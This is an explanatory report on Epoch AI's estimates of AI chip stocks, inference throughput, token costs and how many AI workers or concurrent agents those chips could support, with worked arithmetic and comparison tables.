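# Epoch AI's estimates of inference compute and the size of a possible AI workforce

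## What is being estimated, and how many AI chips are there?

Epoch AI is a research organization that collects data on artificial intelligence, including how much computing power goes into training models, how many specialized chips companies have bought, and what the models cost to run. In 2025 and 2026 it also published estimates of how many AI workers those chips could support. If an AI system could do a person's job, these estimates would help show whether the world has enough chips to run a few thousand copies of it or a few hundred million. The estimates so far range from about 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI alone in 2025 to nearly 2 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives as an upper bound for the near future.

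With variations, the estimates follow one chain of arithmetic:

AI workers = chips × share used for inference × tokens per chip ÷ tokens per unit of human work

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Engineers rate a chip by its FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do each second. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real programs never reach the peak, and utilization is the share of it they do reach. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors, often limits token output more than arithmetic speed does.

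Epoch has measured the possible AI workforce in two units. In 2025 it used the "digital worker", which is enough AI output to match one human's working day on tasks that AI can already do. In 2026 it used the "concurrent agent", which is one continuously running session of a model that carries out tasks. Such a session may do more or less work than one person.

Some of this material comes from Gradient Updates, a newsletter in which individual authors comment on AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says these essays do not necessarily represent the organization's views. The chip counts, however, come from a database that Epoch maintains as an organization.

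### Counting the chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many units they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it starts with the "compute" revenue that the company reports every quarter, which totaled $102 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025 and $111 billion in the three quarters after that. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia told investors about the sales mix, then divides by an average price based on press reports and analysts. For 2025, it assumes a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper-generation chip (the H100 and H200) and $33,000 to $42,000 for the common GB200 version of the newer Blackwell generation.

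Chip prices are the uncertain part of this estimate. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other components raise its revenue per chip, and Epoch widened its price ranges to allow for that instead of modelling it. For example, Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each but 5 million at $25,000.

Epoch's model can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% low, which rounding does not explain. Epoch suspects that it credited some revenue to the wrong generation or set the Blackwell price too high. The Hopper match is weaker evidence for the model, because Epoch had raised its Hopper prices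 for 2024 and 2025 partly in light of Huang's statement. The 15% Blackwell error is small compared with the other uncertainties in the chain of estimates.

Epoch has less evidence for the other designers. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the chips' price from the cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin. It relies mainly on one company disclosure and its knowledge of large data centers for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei. Epoch publishes the results in a public database, *AI Chip Sales*, with 90% confidence intervals where possible. For most of these, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. According to Epoch, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total computing power, so the estimate of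 the total is more reliable than the weaker individual estimates.

To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The ratio is usually similar at 16 bits, so one H100-equivalent is roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at that precision. These figures come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ. The database counts all delivered chips, including any that haven't been switched on, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Epoch expects retirements to matter little because most of the stock was sold in the last two years.

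An early Epoch count covered only Nvidia chips and put their total at about 4×10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, or 4 million H100s. That roughly agrees with Epoch's later, wider database, where the quarterly entries for Nvidia add up to about 4.2 million H100-equivalents for the same date, or 4.7 million with the first Blackwells. The wider database appeared on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the total across all designers as more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May the total was about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's newsletter essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

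The world did not add 5 million H100s between January and May. The figure of 20 million covers sales through December 2025, and the same essay puts sales through September at about 16 million, so the later count mostly takes in one more quarter. At 16-bit precision, 20 million H100-equivalents come to 2×10^22 FLOP/s. (By coincidence the number of physical chips was also about 20 million.)

Epoch last updated the database on November 24, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The newest sales figure it has highlighted is for Google's chips. Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), count about 800,000 TPUs in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, while capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Sellers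 had shipped about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to about 31 million a year later. This is a rough extrapolation, not a number Epoch has published.

### Two growth rates

Epoch has published two growth figures that look inconsistent. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The second rate falls below the interval for the first, so the gap is too large to attribute to noise.

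Most of the difference comes from the period covered. Epoch also fitted the 3.3 figure to quarterly sales, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, but that fit includes 2023. Sales grew roughly sixfold that year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared and Nvidia began selling the H100 in volume. A trend that starts in 2024 excludes that surge. There are signs that growth has slowed further since, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call them statistically insignificant in *The Epoch Brief*. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

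The stock of chips can also grow at a different rate from annual sales. If sales grew at a constant rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because each year's sales are large relative to the existing stock. In the newsletter essay, the stock triples in 2025, as buyers add about 13 million H100-equivalents to fewer than 7 million. If sales rise 2.5-fold in 2026, they add another 33 million to the 20 million already sold, and the stock grows 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's annual growth then falls gradually towards 2.5-fold.

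The lower rate is safer for forecasts. Three years of growth would multiply the stock by 36 at 3.3 times a year, but by only 16 at 2.5 times a year.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

AI chips that have been sold may not be installed yet, and installed chips may be used for tasks such as selecting advertisements. The newsletter essay allows one or two quarters for installation, which leaves 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, which gives the estimate that it had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. Ownership is much more concentrated. The five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, but they rent a lot of it out, including to OpenAI and Anthropic.

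The OpenAI figure is based on the power capacity of its data centers, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, with a short delay. It then divides the power among those chips, allowing 1,275 watts for an H100 in its server and 1,833 for a GB200, plus about 14% for other equipment. A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000 respectively.

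Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
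| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes three months. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch has to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier models, cloud customers and recommendation systems.

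Only part of each developer's compute goes to inference. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024 research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Half of OpenAI's total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% to 7% of the world's operating AI chips. Epoch's count excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

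The same chips can mostly be used for either research or inference, so a developer that earned enough from AI workers could move capacity over from research. How much it would move is a business decision that can't be predicted from hardware data alone. The number of chips used as a starting point matters a great deal to any workforce estimate, even before any assumptions about tokens or human work. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are about 23 times what OpenAI was using for inference.

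The shares are also changing quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends past trends to the end of the decade. It projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow by a factor of 2.3 each year. At that rate, capacity would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 1.3 billion at the end of 2030.

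Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because chips become more efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, dividing by 1.4 means electricity use grows about 1.6-fold, which matches the yearly growth in AI's energy demand projected in *AI in 2030*. That report is inconsistent about the resulting share of world electricity demand, putting AI data centers at 1.2% in one passage and stating in another that they could easily pass 2%. Its hardware projection already looks low, since the stock of computing power tripled in 2025.

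Training could take a growing share of installed computing capacity. A single frontier training run used about 2.5% of it when the report came out, and the report projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of 2025's. Installed capacity would grow only about 64-fold in those five years. Unless training runs get longer, a single run would then use around 40% of the world's AI chips while it lasted, leaving fewer for inference.

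*AI in 2030* lists a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power as possible limits on the buildout, but finds none of them a compelling reason to expect it to stop before 2030. The high-bandwidth memory built into AI chips has since become seriously scarce, and may have been the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

Money may be the harder limit. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At five of the biggest buyers, capital spending was on track to exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, which cannot continue for long, according to the newsletter essay. After that, fourfold yearly growth would require the world to more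 than double its spending every year, and the essay's author thinks this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A large AI workforce in 2030 may therefore depend on a smaller one first earning enough to cover its costs. Flat spending would still add better chips to the stock each year for some years, but the stock would grow much more slowly than the projections assume.

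## What does it cost to run a model, and how many tokens can the chips produce?

The chips sold by the end of 2025 can in theory do about 2×10^22 operations per second. The number of tokens they can produce also depends on memory speed, because a chip running a model often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In both stages, the system saves intermediate results for every token in a part of the chips' memory called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before each new token. The cache grows with context length, the amount of text the model must take into account when writing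 the next token.

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as its example. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. This takes 64 billion operations per token, plus some for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones in the context. At its peak rate, one H100 could therefore process about 15,000 tokens per second.

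A chip must fetch a parameter from memory before doing arithmetic on it. At 4 bits each, Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

In prefill, one pass processes every token in the prompt. The arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond. Each additional prompt adds arithmetic but no time reading the parameters, so arithmetic soon determines how long the pass takes. In decode, each pass produces only one token per user, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes, or 868 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic would take less than 1 millisecond of that time, and the processors would be idle more than 99.9% of the time.

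Serving many users at once fixes most of this. The rack reads the parameters once and writes a token for each user, so 100 users get 100 tokens for little more than the cost of one. Each user still adds some work, because the rack also has to read that user's KV cache.

### Cheap tokens or fast tokens

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled how the cost of a token depends on how fast each user receives them. In the simplest case, one chip serves b users with a model of N parameters, each p bytes in size. The chip has memory bandwidth B and computing rate C. Then:

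time per token = max(p × N ÷ B, 2 × N × b ÷ C)

The first term is the time to read the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Erdil takes the larger because a chip can do both at once. Dividing this time by b gives the chip time per token.

The two terms are equal when b = p × C ÷ 2B, which is about 300 users for a 16-bit model on an H100. Serving fewer users raises the cost per token without making tokens arrive faster. Adding users beyond that point slows the tokens down and doesn't change their cost. So there isn't really a trade-off between cost and speed on a single chip if there are enough users.

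The trade-off appears when a provider splits the model across several chips. Each chip then reads only part of the model, which is faster, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer. These exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. Earlier theory suggested that a provider could keep quadrupling speed by using eight times as many chips, losing only half its utilization each time. Erdil shows that, because of network delays, adding chips beyond some number makes the model slower.

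For Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, Erdil's formula predicts that the fastest setup uses about 26 H100s and generates about 240 tokens per second for each user. Tokens at that speed cost about three times the minimum. This version of Erdil's model is crude, but it fits 2024 market data reasonably well. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens, and Erdil says both its speed and its markup are within a factor of two of the predictions.

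Speed reduces total output much more when a system serves only a few users. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports benchmark results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. With five requests at a time, each user got 161 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests at a time, each user got only 32 tokens per second, a fifth of the speed, but the total was about 48,900, roughly 60 times higher. Users also waited more than nine seconds for their first token, up from 0.2. Any estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce has to assume a speed, and the chips could run far fewer AI workers if each worked faster.

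### How many tokens could the world's Blackwell chips write?

In its essay, Epoch AI considers a scenario in which every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6 and each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. The scenario includes about 1.9 million GB200s in 27,000 racks and 1.5 million GB300s in 21,000 racks.

For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a GB200 rack needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, of which 1 is for the prompt. Memory transfers take 869 milliseconds for the whole group of users served at once, plus 0.5 for each user. Chunked prefill lets the rack process new prompts while it waits for memory, so the total time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time. The two are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, so the rack can't write more than 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about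 670,000 per second, however many users it serves.

Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This saves passes over the parameters, so it helps when memory is the bottleneck. With everything included, the essay gives a rack's theoretical output as 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another.

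Real systems don't reach this, partly because chips lose time communicating with each other. Epoch AI corrected for the losses using 111 test runs from a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That lowers the output to about 400,000 tokens per second per GB200 rack. The 27,000 GB200 racks would then produce 10.8 billion tokens per second, and the GB300 racks would bring the total to about 20 billion.

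The figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation, and its calibration is less reliable than it looks. The uncorrected model overestimated the test results fivefold on average, yet the correction for a full rack is only about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI notes that the error shrinks at higher throughput, but also that the largest Kimi tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Prompt length matters far more than any of this. In each case below, the answer is 1,000 tokens long.

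| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Prompt tokens read per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the shortest prompt to the longest, mostly because the model has to process 16 times as much text for every token it writes. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from attention, which takes more work per token when the context is longer.

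AI workers would probably resemble the long case. Epoch AI took 25,000 tokens as typical for a coding agent, but in August 2026 SemiAnalysis added a test that replays real coding sessions, and its requests are much longer. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request in the first dataset had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. If AI workers' requests are that long, even 500 million tokens per second looks too high.

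On the other hand, Epoch AI assumes that the model reads every prompt from scratch. An agent's prompt mostly repeats its previous one, and a system that has kept the KV cache can skip the repeated part. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius with 512 simultaneous coding sessions. When the server kept caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in this result, but keeping caches does avoid repeated work. Caching probably matters more than the longer prompts do, in which case 500 million is too low for agents.

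The number of tokens also depends on the model. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. It guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi token, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many tokens. Epoch AI also assumes that all these chips do inference all the time, and it leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, much of it in older chips.

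### Why older chips count for less

Those older chips are worse at running agents than their FLOP/s suggest. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that rates each chip by how much of a fixed workload it could serve. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, according to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

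A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows how such a gap can arise. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for the KV caches of about 30 users with 128,000-token contexts, or 4 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20,700 gigabytes and needs to hold the parameters only once for its 72 chips, so it has room for about 60 such users per chip. The H100s run out of memory long before they have enough users to keep their processors busy. The size of the linked group matters even when the chips are nearly identical. In the index, a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a similar B300 in a group of eight.

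This explains the gap between the 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity and the 2.6-fold growth in computing power. The newer chips in the stock had more memory and faster links, so capacity per unit of computing power rose about 1.8-fold. Li expects the pace to slow. The H100-equivalent is still a fair unit for arithmetic, but it can understate how many agents the newest chips can run by a factor of ten.

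### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI's essay argues that a compute crunch is near. It projects that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size will grow about 3.4-fold a year, in line with computing power. Memory bandwidth grows faster, at 4.1-fold a year. But the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about 10-fold a year, and one estimate puts growth across all providers at about the same rate.

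Demand is harder to estimate. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output, and the estimate for all providers is around 5 billion. The Blackwell chips could handle that with short or medium prompts. Epoch AI also estimates how much the world's software engineers would use if they all worked like the heaviest users. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the 47% of developers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that range is probably much too high because it treats Apple's spending cap as average use.

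With short prompts, supply at the end of 2025 was still about five times demand, even at the top of the range. If demand grew 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, that surplus would last about 18 months. If capacity kept growing at the 4.6-fold rate that Li found, it would last about two years. With prompts of 128,000 tokens and no caching, demand may already exceed supply. Anthropic had begun to lower its usage limits at peak hours by the time the essay appeared in May 2026.

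The authors acknowledge several weaknesses in these proxies. They don't know which models produced the tokens, and if small models account for most of the growth, demand for large ones may be growing much more slowly than 10-fold. Contexts may have become longer, which would make each output token more expensive to produce. Many providers have also changed their prices, so some of the growth may be due to cheaper tokens. The comparison also leaves out efficiency improvements, which let a smaller model do what a large one did before but also make new uses worth paying for.

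The growth comparison seems a decent reason to expect the largest models to become scarce, but a weak reason to expect scarcity of AI in general. The authors expect tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models.

### Which price matters?

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For five benchmarks covering math, science and games, they find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date and measure its cost per question. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

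The rate of decline varies by benchmark, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on math. The cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, and attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye that prices can also fall because AI companies sell at a loss.

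Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds much smaller price declines, using 21,024 posted prices across 3,208 models. The price of a given model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

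| Source | What the measure holds fixed | Change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, using the cheapest model that reaches it | Falls 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark performance | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, same model | The model, per token | Falls about 10% |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Model quality, per token | Falls about 52% |
| Zhu, per task | One completed task | No longer falling |

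Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall is much larger than the fall by half in Zhu's index, though both measures adjust for quality. The likely reason is that Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to get a result, while Zhu's index covers the prices that sellers post across the market, including those of models that better ones have undercut. The periods also differ. Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of the models but moves the index by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the headline figure.

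The flat price per task is easier to reconcile with the 13-fold fall, because a fixed level of performance gets cheaper quickly but buyers keep moving to newer models that use more tokens. An earlier version of *The Price of Progress* found the same pattern in benchmarks. The cost of running them stayed flat or rose, even though a given level of performance on one of them, the PhD-level science test, became much cheaper.

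An employer pays for finished work, so the price that matters for an AI worker is that of a task completed by a model good enough for the job. If today's models can already do the job, Roodman and Bye's measure is the better guide, and the cost should keep falling quickly, though perhaps nearer 5-fold a year than 13-fold once the capability is a couple of years old. If the job needs the newest models, Zhu's flat price per task is closer to what the employer will pay. Real jobs also involve longer contexts and more retries than benchmark questions, and someone usually has to check the result. None of these measures includes the cost of that person's time.

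## How many AI workers could the chips run?

Converting tokens into workers also requires an estimate of how many tokens an AI system uses to do what a person does in a working day. In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla tried two ways of estimating this in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. The resulting estimates of the AI workforce ranged from 2.4 million to 80 million workers.

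### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

The essay estimates how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, its leading model at the time, on tasks the model could already do. Based on press reports, it puts OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of them, or 480,000, used for inference (running models for users). At 8-bit precision, those chips would peak at about 8×10^25 operations a day. The essay assumes they run at 5% to 30% of that peak, which gives around 10^25 operations a day.

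OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily compute by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year before. Growth at that rate suggests about 4 billion a day by September, or 16 trillion tokens a day at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, raises the estimate to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two methods has a median of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

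A person's working day can be converted into tokens in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, which is around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is equal to a token of human thought. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI models and measures how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which scales to 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

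| Basis for one working day | Tokens | Digital workers at 19 trillion tokens a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range, which seems the better place for it because METR's tasks at least resemble paid work. But those are all software tasks, and the exchange rate between tokens and human work differs in other fields. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use if we counted human thought in tokens.

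The estimate also does not separate GPT-5's input tokens from its output tokens. Coding agents process far more input than output, so if METR's counts are mostly output, the estimate of 7 million is too high.

When GPT-5 can do the hour-long task, it costs $1 to $10 at $10 per million output tokens, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. OpenAI has since added chips. It had about 870,000 H100-equivalents on inference by the end of 2025, which would raise the median estimate to about 13 million workers if nothing else changed.

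### Counting by the brain's computing power

Instead of counting tokens, some other estimates divide the available FLOP/s by an estimate of the human brain's, usually 10^15. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day come to about 1.2×10^20 per second, which by this method is enough for roughly 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's essay calls this "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate. That must be an error, because its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000, and a factor of 500 would fit a workforce of 50 million.

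Part of the gap comes from working hours. In the brain calculation, every worker thinks 24 hours a day, but a digital worker supplies only eight hours of work. Using eight hours for both raises the brain result to about 350,000 and cuts the gap to 20-fold.

The rest of the difference comes from the amount of computation per token. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, a person thinking at 380 words per minute uses about 10^14 operations per token, which is 200 to 1,200 times what Epoch AI assumes for GPT-5. If GPT-5 needs more tokens than a person for the same work, as it does on METR's tasks, that offsets some of the difference.

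The token method is clearly better for a model that already exists, because one can estimate how much compute the model needs and how much it writes. The brain's computing rate is very uncertain and isn't directly related to how much work GPT-5 can do. It is more useful as a stand-in for the compute needs of models that nobody has built, which is how Erdil used it to estimate when AI could automate most work.

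### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year later Jason Li estimated how many agents all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize the method:

concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in chip production, so Li starts from projected memory shipments and calculates how many GB300-equivalents they would allow. The agents are sessions of models like those behind Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two tools that write and run software. Delays in building data centers could keep some of the chips out of use until after 2027.

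*The Epoch Brief* estimates that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents using frontier models. The range for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 alone is 30 to 60 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once while meeting service targets. Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and its older H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Li's figure for DeepSeek implies a similar number of agents per GB300, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million of these chips. The same chips would run 30 to 170 million frontier agents, or one to five per chip. The choice of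 model therefore changes the total by a factor of 11 to 63, probably more than any plausible error in the chip forecast.

Thirty-three million GB300s would have the computing power of about 80 million H100s. The sales trend gives a similar order of magnitude. Buyers added 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and 2.5-fold growth in each of the next two years would bring the three-year total to almost 130 million.

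Li then converts agents into full-time equivalents. An agent can run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies 4.2 times as many hours. By this measure, 30 to 170 million agents equal 140 to 720 million full-time employees (the figures differ slightly because of rounding), and 1.9 billion agents equal 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be demand for so many agents.

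The multiplier for round-the-clock work applies only if agents have useful work they can do at night and on weekends without anyone answering their questions. The 2025 estimate already includes most of this multiplier, because it divides 24 hours of chip output by eight hours of human work. Adding weekends would raise the estimate from 7 million digital workers to about 10 million full-time equivalents.

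It would be a mistake to read the two estimates as points on a trend.

| | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the chips | OpenAI | Everyone |
| Date | Autumn 2025 | Chips shipped 2025–2027 |
| Share used for inference | 44% | All |
| Unit | Human working day of output, on tasks AI can do | One running session |
| Result | 7 million | 30–170 million, or 1.9 billion with a cheap model |

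The inference share alone greatly changes the estimate. To calculate possible revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, so 6 to 34 million frontier agents would be doing paid work at any moment.

### A cross-check from token supply

Another way to estimate the size of an AI workforce starts with Epoch AI's calculation that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second. Dividing a day's output by METR's figure of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day gives the numbers below. Epoch has not published this workforce estimate.

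| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per day | Workers at 8 million tokens each | Workers at 0.8 million tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128,000 | 43 trillion | 5 million | 54 million |
| 25,000 | 520 trillion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 8,000 | 1,700 trillion | 220 million | 2.2 billion |

The estimates range from 5 million to about 2 billion workers, so prompt length affects the result even more than the tenfold uncertainty about tokens per day of work. Real coding agents most resemble the top row, though storing earlier results instead of recomputing them would move the agents down the table.

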